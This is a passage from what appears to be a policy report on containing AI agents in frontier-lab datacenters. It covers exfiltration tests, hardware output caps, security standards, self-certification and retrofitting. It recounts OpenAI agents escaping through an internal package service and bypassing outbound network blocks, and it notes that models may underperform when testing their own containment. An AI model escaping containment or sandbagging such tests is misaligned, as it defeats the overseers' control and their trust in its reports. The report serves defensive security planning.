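Passing an exfiltration test means only that one tester, with given rights and a given amount of time, found no way out of one configuration. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent tried to reach the internet through the internal package service on May 8 and failed. In a test, that result would have counted as a pass. By May 26, other agents had got out through the same service using the same general kind of attack.

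Fixing the flaws a test finds doesn't prove that a site enforces what it claims, and neither does seeing one control work. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI closed the routes it had discovered in the package service. It resumed cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, and on July 8 agents began using a different, previously unknown flaw in the same service. On July 9, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked an agent that tried to connect to the internet directly, but the agent then went around them through the package service.

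Running more tests helps, but even hundreds of failed escape attempts don't rule out frequent escapes. Suppose 300 test agents try independently to escape and all of them fail. The lab can then be 95% confident that the chance of success per attempt is below about 1%. If it runs 10,000 agents a day and all of them try to escape, up to about 100 could still succeed each day.

The calculation also assumes the test agents are as capable as the agents the lab needs to contain. A stronger model may find a flaw that every earlier one missed, as one OpenAI model did before it posted its results to GitHub. A lab can repeat the search with each new model, but that model would be testing its own containment and may not try its hardest.

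Measurements of physical limits depend much less on the tester's skill. A transmitter that can send only 0.76 megabits per second sends no faster when a more capable agent controls it. Such an agent might compress the weights further or find another route, so the lab still has to search for other routes. But the measured rate should stay valid until someone changes the equipment, whereas a search that found no software flaws loses much of its value when the next model arrives. A judge should therefore ask which kind of evidence the lab is offering.

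### Standards to test against

Auditors usually compare a site with a written standard, but Guo and Tomlinson report that AI datacenter security has no established standards yet. Labs can instead cite certificates based on general security standards. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, examined whether these standards fit a datacenter with one owner and one tenant that trains frontier models. It covered several NIST frameworks, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, and SOC 2, a common basis for audits of technology companies.

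It found that these standards work well in the settings they were designed for, which did not include AI training. They focus on traffic entering and leaving a site, but most traffic in a training cluster stays inside, and the links between accelerators have no point where it can be inspected. The standards also don't treat weights and checkpoints as critical data. An ISO certificate can therefore be accurate and still provide almost no evidence about whether an agent could copy the weights.

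The analysis recommends starting from the strictest NIST baseline and writing an overlay, a document that adds or changes controls for a particular setting. It also recommends putting the management network in the most protected tier. The Level 5 draft, which came out a month later, is such an overlay.

Two other standards are in development. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July workshop lists a talk by Jair Aguirre called "RAND SL3 Standard" and one by Bennett Tomlinson, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), on a security standard framework for AI datacenters. Neither text appears to be public. Guo and Tomlinson's draft, which followed a few days after the workshop, is meant to lay the groundwork for part of the government framework.

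| Yardstick | Status in December 2026 | Use for judging limits on agents |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation for American Innovation's gap analysis | Published in February | Shows what ordinary certificates miss, but isn't a standard to pass |
| RAND's SL3 standard | On a workshop agenda in July | Likely to cover insiders, perhaps without a hardware cap |
| CAISI's framework | In development | Too early to tell |
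| Level 5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues | Version 0.1, published in March | Requires a hardware cap and exfiltration tests, but leaves the numbers to the lab |

The guess about the SL3 standard is based on RAND's 2024 scale, where hardware limits on output first appear at Level 4. If the new standard follows that scale, a lab could pass it with an output cap enforced only in software. Level 3 would still be an achievement for most labs, but a certificate at that level wouldn't show whether the cap holds against an agent with administrator rights.

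### Whether self-certification means much

A lab could also claim to meet a good standard without actually meeting it. Under the Level 5 draft, the lab's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies that the building meets the rules. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question how much assurance private self-certification gives compared with government accreditation.

In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, health records and payment cards, and then rated four approaches for AI.

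| Approach | Who checks | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | Government inspectors and penetration testers | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Outside assessors | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by industry | Outside assessors and an industry committee | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
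| Self-regulation with government help | No formal check | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgments. Mitch and colleagues say there is too little public data on security outcomes to establish which regime works best, and they interviewed relatively few current employees of AI labs. Still, their cases give reasons to doubt private certificates. In the payment card industry, some of the scanning tools used for certification didn't consistently detect known weaknesses, so companies with serious security holes were sometimes certified. Electricity companies had voluntary rules for years, but some didn't fully follow them, and Congress made enforcement possible in 2005.

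Government oversight has a mixed record too. The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without reviewing its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants. The office that enforces health privacy rules lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and incidents rose. Industry also has expertise that regulators may lack, and companies may take rules more seriously if they helped write them.

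AI has unusually few labs, which favors government checks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with roughly five labs, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new industry of private assessors. But it warns that requiring assessment before release would work only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model.

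The value of self-certification depends on who relies on it. A security officer who wants to know whether the lab's own agents are contained has good reason to test honestly, but may hesitate to sign a finding that would halt the lab's largest training run. Outsiders can't tell whether the officer held back, so for them a signature alone is weak evidence. It would be considerably stronger if the lab also published the limit, the date of the last test, who carried it out and what rights the tester had.

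### What a lab can add later

OpenAI's changes since July, which include more sensors on hosts, show how much a lab can add to clusters already in use. A lab can also quickly install a slow transmitter on an existing cable, but it probably takes much longer to find out what traffic needs to cross that cable and reduce it enough to fit.

Other features have to be planned earlier. Chipmakers must build security features into an accelerator before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. Construction plans should include shielding and the closed shell around a Red Zone, and layers of fences and controlled areas affect the choice of site.

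A lab worried mainly about its own agents can postpone some of the building work, such as fences, because agents can't physically break in. Missing chip features are harder to work around. If the accelerators don't protect their memory from a compromised host, the lab has to rely on enclaves in the processor or keep agents off those hosts.

The Level 5 target of 2028 or 2029 leaves little room for delay. Petrie and Aarne guessed that changing the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. Their guess was about a different feature, but if it applies here, work that began today would finish between late 2027 and late 2030. Most of the slower half of that range falls after the target. Nevo has proposed a national program to speed up the work by developing hardware, software, staff and facilities at the same time.

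RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that labs or governments could use proven technology to build highly secure datacenters for running finished models today. The design keeps features to a minimum and uses formal methods (mathematical checks) for the most critical parts. Its limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access narrow its use, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software makes a site far easier to verify, but agents doing research change the software throughout the day.

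There is little public information on how much a lab's research would slow down. OpenAI has given no percentage for the delays it describes, and the 10% to 13% slowdown from confidential computing covers only training on a single server. The SL5 Task Force's planned measurements of productivity would greatly help labs decide whether to build an air gap. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the value of computing time lost during an incident also complicates decisions about containing an intruder and recovering afterward.

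The tests should take little computing time by comparison. Measuring a cap mostly occupies the outgoing link, so training inside the enclave could continue. Even stopping the whole enclave for an hour every week would reduce its computing time by only 0.6%.
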